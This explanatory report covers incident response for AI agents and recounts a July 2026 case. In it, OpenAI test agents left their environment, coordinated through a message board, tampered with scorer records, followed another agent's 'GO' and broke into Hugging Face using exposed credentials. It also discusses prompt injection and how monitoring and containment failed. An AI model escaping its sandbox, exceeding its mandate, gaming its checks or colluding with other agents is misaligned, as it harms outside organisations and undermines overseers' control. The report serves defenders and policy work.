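# Planning for AI agent failures and loss of control in cyber resilience and incident response

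## Cyber resilience plans and what they assume

Cyber resilience is an organisation's ability to keep its essential functions going through a cyber disruption and to recover from it. A hospital with good cyber resilience can keep admitting patients while its records system is down, and can get the records back. Incident response is the part that starts when something has gone wrong. It involves finding out what is happening, limiting the damage, restoring what was lost and telling the people who need to know. Organisations have had written incident response plans for decades, mostly designed for attackers and outages. Many now also run AI agents, which are AI systems that can act toward a goal with limited supervision. An agent can cause harm without any attacker by doing things nobody authorised, and how well existing plans handle that depends on what they assume.

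The arrangements have three layers. An incident response policy sets out who has authority to act, for example to disconnect or shut down a system. The plan describes how the whole organisation will handle incidents, including who leads, how to rank severity and when to call in outside help. A playbook lists, in order, the steps and decisions for one type of incident, such as ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays), and names the people responsible. A company might have one plan and a dozen playbooks.

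A security operations centre monitors logs and automated alerts for signs of trouble, often around the clock, and an incident response team takes over when there is an incident to handle. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) note in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* that these people may be on staff, contracted from a security provider, or on call from elsewhere, and that lawyers, press officers and the owners of the affected systems are usually involved too. If a provider does the work, they say the contract should state which actions it may take on its own authority, such as immediately switching off a service to contain an incident.

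### Six functions and one stolen password

Much of the vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards and guidance. Its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF 2.0) sorts what a security programme should achieve into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, is older than its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). The first edition came out in 2004 and the second revision in 2012 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). The 2012 text described a cycle of preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and review, which a separate team went through once per incident. Nelson and colleagues replaced this cycle in revision 3, published in April 2025. They write that incidents in 2012 were fairly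 rare and usually over in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months and the lessons can't wait until the end. They also decided that no static document could keep up with the technical detail, so revision 3 leaves out most of the how-to guidance. It goes through the CSF 2.0 outcomes one by one and rates how much each matters to incident response.

The Detect, Respond and Recover functions make up incident response, while Govern, Identify and Protect cover broader preparation that continues whether or not an incident has occurred. The Improvement category within Identify collects lessons from all six functions and feeds them back into those functions.

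Suppose an attacker buys an accounts clerk's password, which leaked from another website where the clerk had reused it. Under Govern, the company's leaders approved a policy months ago that lets the duty analyst lock any staff account without asking, but leaves shutting down the payments system to the finance director. Under Identify, the IT staff listed the company's systems and who can reach them, so the analyst can see that a clerk's account opens the invoice database. The safeguards under Protect are backups, permissions no wider than the job needs, and a second login step such as a code on a phone.

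That second login step would probably stop the incident here, but many organisations still lack it. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes a widespread attack in February 2026 in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services and got into devices with credentials stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication.

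Suppose the clerk's account also lacked the second login step. Under Detect, a login at three in the morning from a country where the company has no staff raises an alert. So far this is only what Nelson and colleagues call an adverse event, and somebody has to look further before declaring an incident. The analyst phones the clerk, who was asleep. Under Respond, the analyst locks the account, ends its open sessions, takes the clerk's laptop off the network as a precaution and saves the logs. Incident handlers trace what the intruder opened and find altered bank details for two suppliers, while the lawyers work out whom the company has to notify. Under Recover, staff restore the supplier records from a backup they have checked, issue new credentials, confirm that payments are running normally and close the incident. Under Improvement, they record that older accounts never got the second login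 step, and somebody fixes the gap that week.

### Agents, credentials and prompt injection

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software and tools. The model alone only produces output, mostly text. The software around it, called scaffolding, gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as tools for searching files, running commands, querying databases and sending email. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats, for minutes or days, until the task is done or something stops it. Further software can coordinate several sub-agents, and *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA that builds on CSF 2.0 and SP 800-61, covers such systems.

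An agent's operator is the organisation that runs it. The agent's mandate is the set of tasks, systems and actions that the operator has authorised, explicitly or by clear implication.

To query the invoice database, an agent has to log in. The operator gives it a credential, such as a password, a key that identifies a program to an online service, or a token that expires after a while. The quick way is to let the agent use an employee's account, or an account that several programs share, with a key that never expires. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), which the agency circulated before a working session with outside experts that May, proposes instead that each agent have its own identity, short-lived credentials, and only the access its task requires. The operator would also keep an inventory of every tool and outside service the agent can reach. The essay also proposes keeping passwords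 and keys out of prompts, the text that goes into the model, because the model can repeat them in its output.

An agent's permissions nearly always let it do more than its mandate covers. For example, an agent allowed to edit supplier records so that it can correct addresses can usually edit the bank details too.

Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on in the same stream of text, so anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to instruct it. An attacker might send an invoice with text hidden from human readers that tells the agent to email the supplier list to an outside address, and the agent may comply. NIST proposes defending against this by treating all outside content as untrusted, keeping the operator's instructions separate from users' text and tool results, and checking the model's requests before carrying out any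 sensitive action.

Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, class prompt injection as an attack on AI, along with model theft and poisoned training data. Such attacks are getting steady attention, and NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. Prompt injection could cause an agent to email the supplier list to an outside address, but the agent could also do this because it misread its task. In the first hour, responders may be unable to tell which happened.

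### What agents strain

The plan that dealt with the clerk's password worked partly because there was somebody to keep out. Nelson and colleagues give seven examples of incidents, and all seven involve an attacker. Their definition of an incident, which they take from federal law, is broader. It includes threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, as well as violations of security or acceptable use policies, whoever commits them. Under that definition, the existing plan can already cover an agent that reads files outside its mandate.

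Investigation methods carry over less well to agents. Incident handlers are used to asking how an intruder got in, what the intruder wants and whether there is a hidden way back. But an agent gets its access from the operator, so its login is valid, and each of its actions may be within its permissions. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Nelson listed the roles AI might play in an incident as target, deceiver and force-multiplier, with the last two serving either an attacker or a defender. An agent that goes wrong with nobody behind it doesn't fit any of these roles. At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed a separate category that would include it, covering harm from misuse or malfunction. Their examples of malfunction include reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not intend. They also asked whether existing guidance is sufficient, and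 left the question open.

Locking the clerk's account also worked because that account was the attacker's only way in. An agent may hold credentials for a dozen services, and it may have started sub-agents or scheduled jobs that keep running after someone stops it. If it shares an account with the payroll software, locking that account also stops payroll. Much of this is a design fault that the operator can fix by giving the agent its own identity, so that there is again a single account to lock. The operator has to do this before an incident, because nobody can untangle shared credentials during one.

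Failures of AI agents are also hard to reproduce. With most software, an engineer who knows the version and the input can reproduce a failure, find the cause, patch it and show that the patch works. A language model's output usually involves some randomness and depends on its entire input, which after a long task can run to hundreds of pages that nobody kept. The developer (the organisation that trained the model) may also have replaced the model since the failure. One clean rerun is therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, describe AI behaviour as more opaque and harder to predict than that of other computer systems, and its vulnerabilities as harder to verify and diagnose. They add that some of these vulnerabilities are inherent in the model or its training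 data. An operator that rents the model cannot patch those.

Finally, people had time to judge the alert, make a phone call and lock the account. Nelson and colleagues expect that an organisation's leadership may decide on bigger steps, such as shutting down a critical service. That is reasonable when an outage is expensive, and it works as long as leaders can meet before the damage grows too large. But an agent can take hundreds of actions while a manager is joining a call. Of all the strains, this is probably the least specific to agents, because ransomware can also spread through a network in minutes, and many organisations already let software isolate an infected machine without waiting for a person. With agents, the difficulty is choosing in advance which ones to cut off mid-task, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave it in a worse state than if it had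 finished or never begun.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST's main attempt to fit AI into CSF 2.0 is the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which Megas and colleagues released as a preliminary draft in December 2025. They assume that the reader already has a security programme, and they add AI considerations to the framework's outcomes under three focus areas. Secure covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, Defend covers using AI in cyber defence, and Thwart covers withstanding attackers who use AI. None of these is specifically about an agent that exceeds its mandate with no attacker involved. Secure comes closest, or Defend if the agent is one of the organisation's own security tools.

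Under Respond, Megas and colleagues suggest coordinating with the suppliers of AI services, setting criteria for triaging AI-related reports and creating new incident categories for them. They want investigators to preserve an AI system's logs, inputs, outputs and chains of decisions, along with records of the data and methods its developer used to train the model. They also warn that diagnosis may require new tools and expertise.

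The draft is not quite consistent on containment. Its Secure column says that incidents started by AI can move at faster-than-human speeds, which makes containing them more important, but that the methods of containment "remain the same". The Defend column of the same row calls for AI-specific steps, such as rapidly disabling a compromised agent's autonomy and privileges. Both can be true up to a point. Removing an agent's privileges works like locking a clerk's account, provided that the operator knows where all the privileges are.

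For Recover, Megas and colleagues describe recoveries of varying difficulty. In the simplest case, staff restore data from a backup, update software or change credentials. A harder case means going back to an older version of the system, and the hardest may require retraining the model completely, which most operators would have to ask the developer to do. They also recommend deciding in advance what should trigger the rollback of an AI component, and regularly testing backups and earlier models in case they have degraded.

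Many of the entries give no AI-specific advice and state only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. Readers asked NIST to explain what this meant. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* reports more than 1,400 comments from 144 submissions and lists the particular problems of agents among the recurring themes. Participants at a January 2026 workshop had also asked for consistent terminology and worked use cases, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026).

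NIST proposed how the Profile should cover agents in an essay circulated before the working session of 5 May 2026, so the essay does not include participants' responses. NIST considered adding a separate section on agents, adding agent material throughout the Profile, or adding it only to the outcomes where agents make a real difference. It preferred the last option, arguing that a separate section would be hard to apply alongside the rest of the Profile and that agent material throughout would give one kind of AI too much weight.

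The examples in the essay go well beyond the December draft. For Respond, NIST proposes playbooks for prompt injection, compromised credentials, and "unintended autonomous actions", which can happen without an attacker. It also proposes the ability to quarantine an agent's identity and suspend its tools quickly, and emergency access, with approval and logging, for staff who have to intervene. For Recover, it lists kill switches, rollback, fresh credentials, and a test that the corrective action worked before the agent gets its access back. NIST was still asking the participants which risks from agents it had missed, and gave goal drift and the poisoning of an agent's stored memory as examples.

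None of this guidance is final. In a news release about the preliminary draft, NIST said it planned to publish a fuller public draft during 2026. It has since renamed the project, and the page for its *Cyber SI Profile* lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". No newer draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November bulletin on the May workshop where Nelson, Raunak and Cihon spoke, also lists an update to Revision 3 of SP 800-61 as future work but gives no date.

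## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and, without being instructed to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face handled the break-in as an attack by an unknown intruder, while OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents were responsible. Both companies have since published detailed accounts, so readers can follow the response step by step and see which parts of an ordinary incident response plan worked.

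The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of secret text, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the test environment to have no direct internet access. The models used were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The internal model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack.

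### Warning signs inside OpenAI

Nearly everything known about the weeks before the break-in comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The date of the first sign depends on what counts as one. The report's table of events starts on 20 April, when agents first wrote a stray file to an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The report's narrative starts on 8 May, when an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get online. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the package service asking other agents for a missing file. Fortune (2026), reporting on a talk by two OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference, gives 7 May as the origin. OpenAI pieced these dates together afterwards, and nobody is known to have noticed anything until late May.

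By 26 May agents were using the package service as a message board, and some had reached the internet. They had also found Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally exposed online, and they used them to write files there more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity is connected to the July intrusion. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw some of the forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, the leaders who handled the July response were not aware of the message board or what it meant.

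Neither document records whom that team told. Response plans usually have a reporting channel, but people only use it if they think they are looking at an incident, and this team saw a model behaving oddly in training. There seems to have been no rule about which kinds of model behaviour had to be reported to the security staff. OpenAI has since said it is writing one.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about port sweeps, which search a network for machines that accept connections. Responders traced them to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but port sweeps probably seemed less alarming because they came from a hacking test. OpenAI presumably could have stopped the run but didn't. Agents had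 obtained administrator rights on the package service the day before the alert, and they kept using them for another week.

The service then collapsed under the volume of agent activity late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July and found that somebody or something had administrator-level control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it with tighter access and reported the flaw to the vendor. This would have been a good response to a human intruder, but OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

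The responders had repaired the server, but the models were unchanged. Some of the agents that rebuilt the message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. An ordinary recovery plan includes checks that the system is clean and the vulnerability is closed, but both checks can pass while the cause of the incident remains and can be switched back on. The recovery part of the plan was unsuited to agents because none of its conditions for restarting concerned the agents themselves.

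OpenAI's August technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its summary from the same month goes slightly further, saying they "should have".

### The attack

Most of the information about the agents' behaviour comes from an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on the evening of 8 July one of them started what became the main new message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about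 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI (2026) wrote when it first disclosed its role that the models had broken in to get test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of starting the board. They were mainly after clues about the automated scorer, because they expected it to check how they had obtained the flag. The scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag. OpenAI's August summary also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, so responders could not have relied on them to stop once they had the answers.

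On the morning of 10 July, an agent posted to the board 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it had found in a public dataset. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, agents first took confidential data, including credentials, from Hugging Face's production servers. By 16:07 they were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

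Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, but could not identify it. Neither company lists such a shutdown among its response steps. The attack had therefore already weakened considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

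By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's private network and its internal messaging, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. They also copied some private data into public datasets on Hugging Face, where other agents could access it.

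The incident extended beyond OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI's update of 28 July lists four accounts on four other services that agents had entered using exposed credentials. Agents had also been running code since 9 July in a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had put online. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

It is less clear whether the agents took users' data. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem for security chiefs, wrote on the site of SANS, a security training institute, that according to Hugging Face no user data was taken. About a month later, OpenAI reported that an agent had downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The two companies may be using "user data" differently, or the later finding may have corrected the earlier one.

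### Hugging Face's response and the models that refused

For Hugging Face, this was an attack, so a plan written for attackers mostly fitted. Its anomaly detection system, which uses a language model to sort through security logs, flagged the intrusion by connecting several weak signals. The company closed the flaws, changed the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion run "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". At the time, the company did not know whose system it was.

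The delay at Hugging Face happened over the weekend. Lee writes that the early probing produced low-confidence alerts, each below the threshold for calling somebody. Hugging Face also says it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerting had not been reliable. Both weaknesses are common and have little to do with AI, except that agents can do a lot of damage in one weekend. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed, 7,677 took place on the Saturday, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

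The investigation ran into a problem that the plan did not cover. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to help reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. The analysis required sending these models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the developers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker.

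Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so no outside filter blocked the work, and the attack data and stolen credentials never left the company. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of the usual days. It advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident. Lee goes further and argues that an arrangement to request exceptions from a commercial provider doesn't count as a fallback.

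That may be a little too strong, because OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models, and approval obtained in advance would have avoided at least some of the refusals. But the filters also hindered the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, when they used GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI's offices, until OpenAI gave them a version without the cyber filters. A filter that relaxed for anyone claiming to be a responder would be easy to abuse, and Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

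Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because scattered pieces of benchmark code looked just like real rootkits, software that intruders use to hide their presence. The Cloud Security Alliance, which published the post-mortem Lee worked on, counts mass replacement of credentials among the steps that worked.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face on 17 July after reading its disclosure. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this first contact to 16 July, based on the Black Hat talk. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Response plans for a supplier breach generally include that question but seldom include a check on whether the organisation's own systems caused the breach, and OpenAI does not report making such a check at this stage.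 Journalists had no reason to suspect OpenAI either. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the breach as a sign of a shift to AI-led hacking and did not mention a laboratory test.

OpenAI monitors the chain of thought of many of its models (the text a model writes as it works through a task), but it had not turned these monitors on for the ExploitGym runs, where they might have caught the agents earlier. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It tested this after the incident, using monitoring it had since improved with the incident in mind. The claim is still plausible, because many agents were very open in their reasoning about what they were doing.

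The first alert that led to action came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own network. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and took full control of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI has since said it is building a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company, so responders probably lacked a quick way to do this.

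The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and called Hugging Face to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response to the same incident. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package service, though OpenAI does not say when. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

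OpenAI reported that all workloads from the research model's family were shut down by 23 July. It stopped training and running the model and its derivatives on 25 July, then found another, little-used version and shut it down on 29 July.

The intervals below use OpenAI's dates, except for the end of Hugging Face's containment, which comes from noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline.

| From | To | Interval |
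|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees forbidden activity (about 26 May) | Agents take data from Hugging Face's servers (11 July) | About 46 days |
| Port-sweep alert (27 June) | Agents take data from Hugging Face's servers | 14 days |
| OpenAI opens a security incident (5 July) | Agents take data from Hugging Face's servers | 6 days |
| Agents take data from Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face has cut off access (13 July) | At most 58 hours |
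| Hugging Face has cut off access | Hugging Face discloses publicly (16 July) | 3 days |
| Agents take data from Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach (20 July) | 9 days |
| Hugging Face discloses publicly | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | 4 days |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | OpenAI discloses publicly (21 July) | 1 day |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | OpenAI publishes its technical report (26 August) | 37 days |

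OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly, telling Hugging Face the day it found out and the public the day after. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins criticised the tone of the announcement, which he called "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on 25 July that he had asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

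### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period for them to investigate as 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the sighting in late May and the days up to 19 July when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also excluded safeguards, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators therefore provide good evidence about what the agents did, but almost none about why OpenAI's staff missed the signs. OpenAI's own account is the only source on that question, though the company says the security firm CrowdStrike helped it validate key findings.

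OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of agent activity on the message board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they say so. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

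They needed that access because the transcripts were far too long to read. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model deliberately misled them, though they saw no case of it. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the agents under investigation had faked, in what appeared to be small tests. The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are best treated as estimates.

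### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, set severity levels and name the teams that must respond. It will also specify who may pause a run, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. If these rules had existed, the late-May sighting would probably have reached the security team, and someone would have had to approve the 7 July restart.

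Some of the changes were already in place in August. Chain-of-thought monitors now page researchers and security engineers, at any hour for the most severe alerts. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI also now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

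OpenAI was still developing the severity levels, the company-wide tool for halting evaluations, and a way to end a run automatically if nobody answers a page. An hour is also a long time by the standard of this incident, because on 19 July the agents went from reading the store of secrets to full control of a server in about 75 minutes.

Most of the evidence that the reforms are real is OpenAI's own description of them, since the METR and Redwood investigators did not assess them. OpenAI's actions do show that it was willing to slow down. It paused reinforcement training on the models it was preparing to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra. But these delays aren't evidence that a security analyst paged in the middle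 of the night will stop an important experiment.

### Loss of control or familiar failures

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, adds that it might be the last such warning. The agents' reasoning supports taking it this seriously. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then joined in. One paused for this reason, but resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, treating the message as authorisation. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. A few refused, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

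Others see the incident as mostly an ordinary security failure. Users had left credentials exposed online, many test runs shared one login, and staff explained away an alert. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, argues that existing detection rules already cover such behaviour. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

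If loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is very difficult or impossible, this incident does not qualify. Hugging Face cut the agents off by revoking their access, and OpenAI could shut them down because they ran on its machines. The agents' narrow aims also helped. The investigators found that the agents had tampered with records to fool the automated scorer, and saw no reasoning about deceiving people. Agents trying to hide from staff could have been much harder to find, particularly after 19 July, when the actual agents held credentials for the monitoring tool.

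The familiar failures explain the break-in better than they explain OpenAI's delay. Exposed credentials and a slow weekend can account for most of Hugging Face's 58 hours. At OpenAI, about 55 days passed between the first sighting of the agents' activity and the discovery that they had attacked another company. Staff came across the activity three times in that period, and after the third they repaired the server and restarted the evaluations.

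## When an agent's action counts as an incident, and how serious it is

OpenAI's staff seem to have had no written rule for when a model's odd behaviour counted as an incident. On 16 October 2026, three months after agents broke into Hugging Face, three US agencies published guidance with a definition that could serve as such a rule. Operators still have to decide what counts as "significant" and how to score severity.

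### The October 2026 guidance

The guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA covers incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence wrote it with the National Security Agency's Super Intelligence Security Center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend US government networks and critical infrastructure.

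US federal documents have called AI "super intelligence", or SI, since autumn 2026. Johnson (2026) describes this as the government's "now-preferred term" in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The term doesn't imply that the systems are more intelligent than people, and the agencies use "SI agent" to mean an ordinary AI agent.

Johnson reports that the guidance came after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed over the summer that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations. The practices are voluntary and mainly meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that they focus particularly on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, which fairly describes what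 OpenAI was running in July. The agencies say the practices may also suit organisations that deploy agents. In a press release four days later, NSA (2026) urged every organisation that uses AI to adopt them.

There are ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls and put them in place. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
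| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and secure the monitors themselves. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before agents resume. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. |

Much of this will be familiar to anyone who has used CSF 2.0, whose outcomes the agencies cite throughout. A less familiar item under the first practice is that operators should design their security on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Security teams assume this about intruders but seldom about software their own company installed.

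### What makes an event a control incident

A control incident happens when one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise limits the operator has set. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and include policies, technical controls and security measures, but they must serve to define the agent's task or preserve people's ability to oversee it. The incident can occur during development, evaluation or ordinary use.

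The agencies don't define "significant", but a workable reading is that an action is significant if it did real harm or weakened a control that the operator relies on. Harm to outsiders can't be the threshold, because the agencies say a control incident need not affect anyone outside the operator. The size of the action is also a poor guide. Reading one file from the wrong folder is probably not significant, but an agent that switches off its own activity log changes only one setting and stops its operator from seeing what it does. Operators need some threshold because there may be many events to sort. Johnson writes that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

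An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies give two examples of direction by an adversary, which are prompt injection and a model that somebody has deliberately backdoored by building in hidden behaviour. They count the agent's actions in these cases as instructed, and so don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

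They don't mention instructions from other agents. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent paused, then resumed when another told it to go. It is probably sensible to treat the whole group as having acted uninstructed, since no person started the chain, but an operator that runs many agents should state this in its own policy.

The action also has to compromise a limit that the operator set. The limit can be implicit, because nobody can list everything an agent mustn't do. Limits set by anyone else don't count, so an agent that carries out its operator's illegal instruction may break the law without causing a control incident.

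If a control blocks the action, the event is a near-miss. The agencies define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent that tries to delete the backups and gets a permission error is a clear case. "Reasonably foreseeable" could cover far too much, because nearly every agent's permissions let it do more than its mandate allows. Since the definition requires an "occurrence", it helps to record a near-miss only when something has happened, such as a blocked attempt or a control that turned out to be switched off.

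For an incident plan, the wording in the guidance itself is better than the looser definition in NSA's press release. The press release covers any significant action by an agent that affects the real world and is "outside of the user's intent". That definition would leave out an agent that disabled its log and then did nothing else. It would include prompt injection, because an agent following a hidden command is acting outside the user's intent. It also relies on the user's intent instead of the operator's, and the two may be different people. If a shop's agent grants a customer a refund that the shop's rules forbid, the definition would miss it, because the customer is the user and intended to get the refund.

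### Cybersecurity incidents, misuse and malfunction

Under the US legal definition, which Nelson and colleagues use in SP 800-61, an event is a cybersecurity incident if it actually or imminently threatens information or information systems without lawful authority. An event is also an incident if it breaches, or imminently threatens to breach, the law or an organisation's rules on security and acceptable use.

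According to the agencies, the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can therefore be both, as the Hugging Face break-in was. The theft of the clerk's password was only a cybersecurity incident, because no agent took part. The agencies' examples of control incidents outside cybersecurity include agents that, without authorisation, move physical machinery, contact outside parties or make payments.

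The overlap is probably larger than these examples suggest. If a company's acceptable use policy forbids agents from contacting customers, an agent that does so has violated the policy, and the second part of the legal definition applies. An operator can therefore bring most control incidents under its existing plan by writing its policies to cover agents. An imminent threat is a full cybersecurity incident under the legal definition, so the same event can be both a near-miss under the October guidance and a cybersecurity incident in law.

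Misuse and malfunction mostly fall outside the definition of a control incident. At NIST's May workshop, Raunak and Cihon put them in a category defined by harm, which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must have caused. A criminal who gets a model to help build a weapon is misusing it, but the model has done what somebody told it to do. A chatbot that invents a court case has malfunctioned, usually without breaching any limit on its task or oversight. Reward hacking can fall inside or outside the control definition. An agent that finds a silly but permitted way to score well has malfunctioned, while one that tampers with the scorer has probably caused a control incident, even if nobody was harmed.

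### Four cases in an accounts department

Suppose the company whose clerk lost a password now runs an agent in its accounts department. The agent's mandate is to match invoices to orders, correct suppliers' addresses and pay invoices of up to $10,000. The finance manager approves anything larger.

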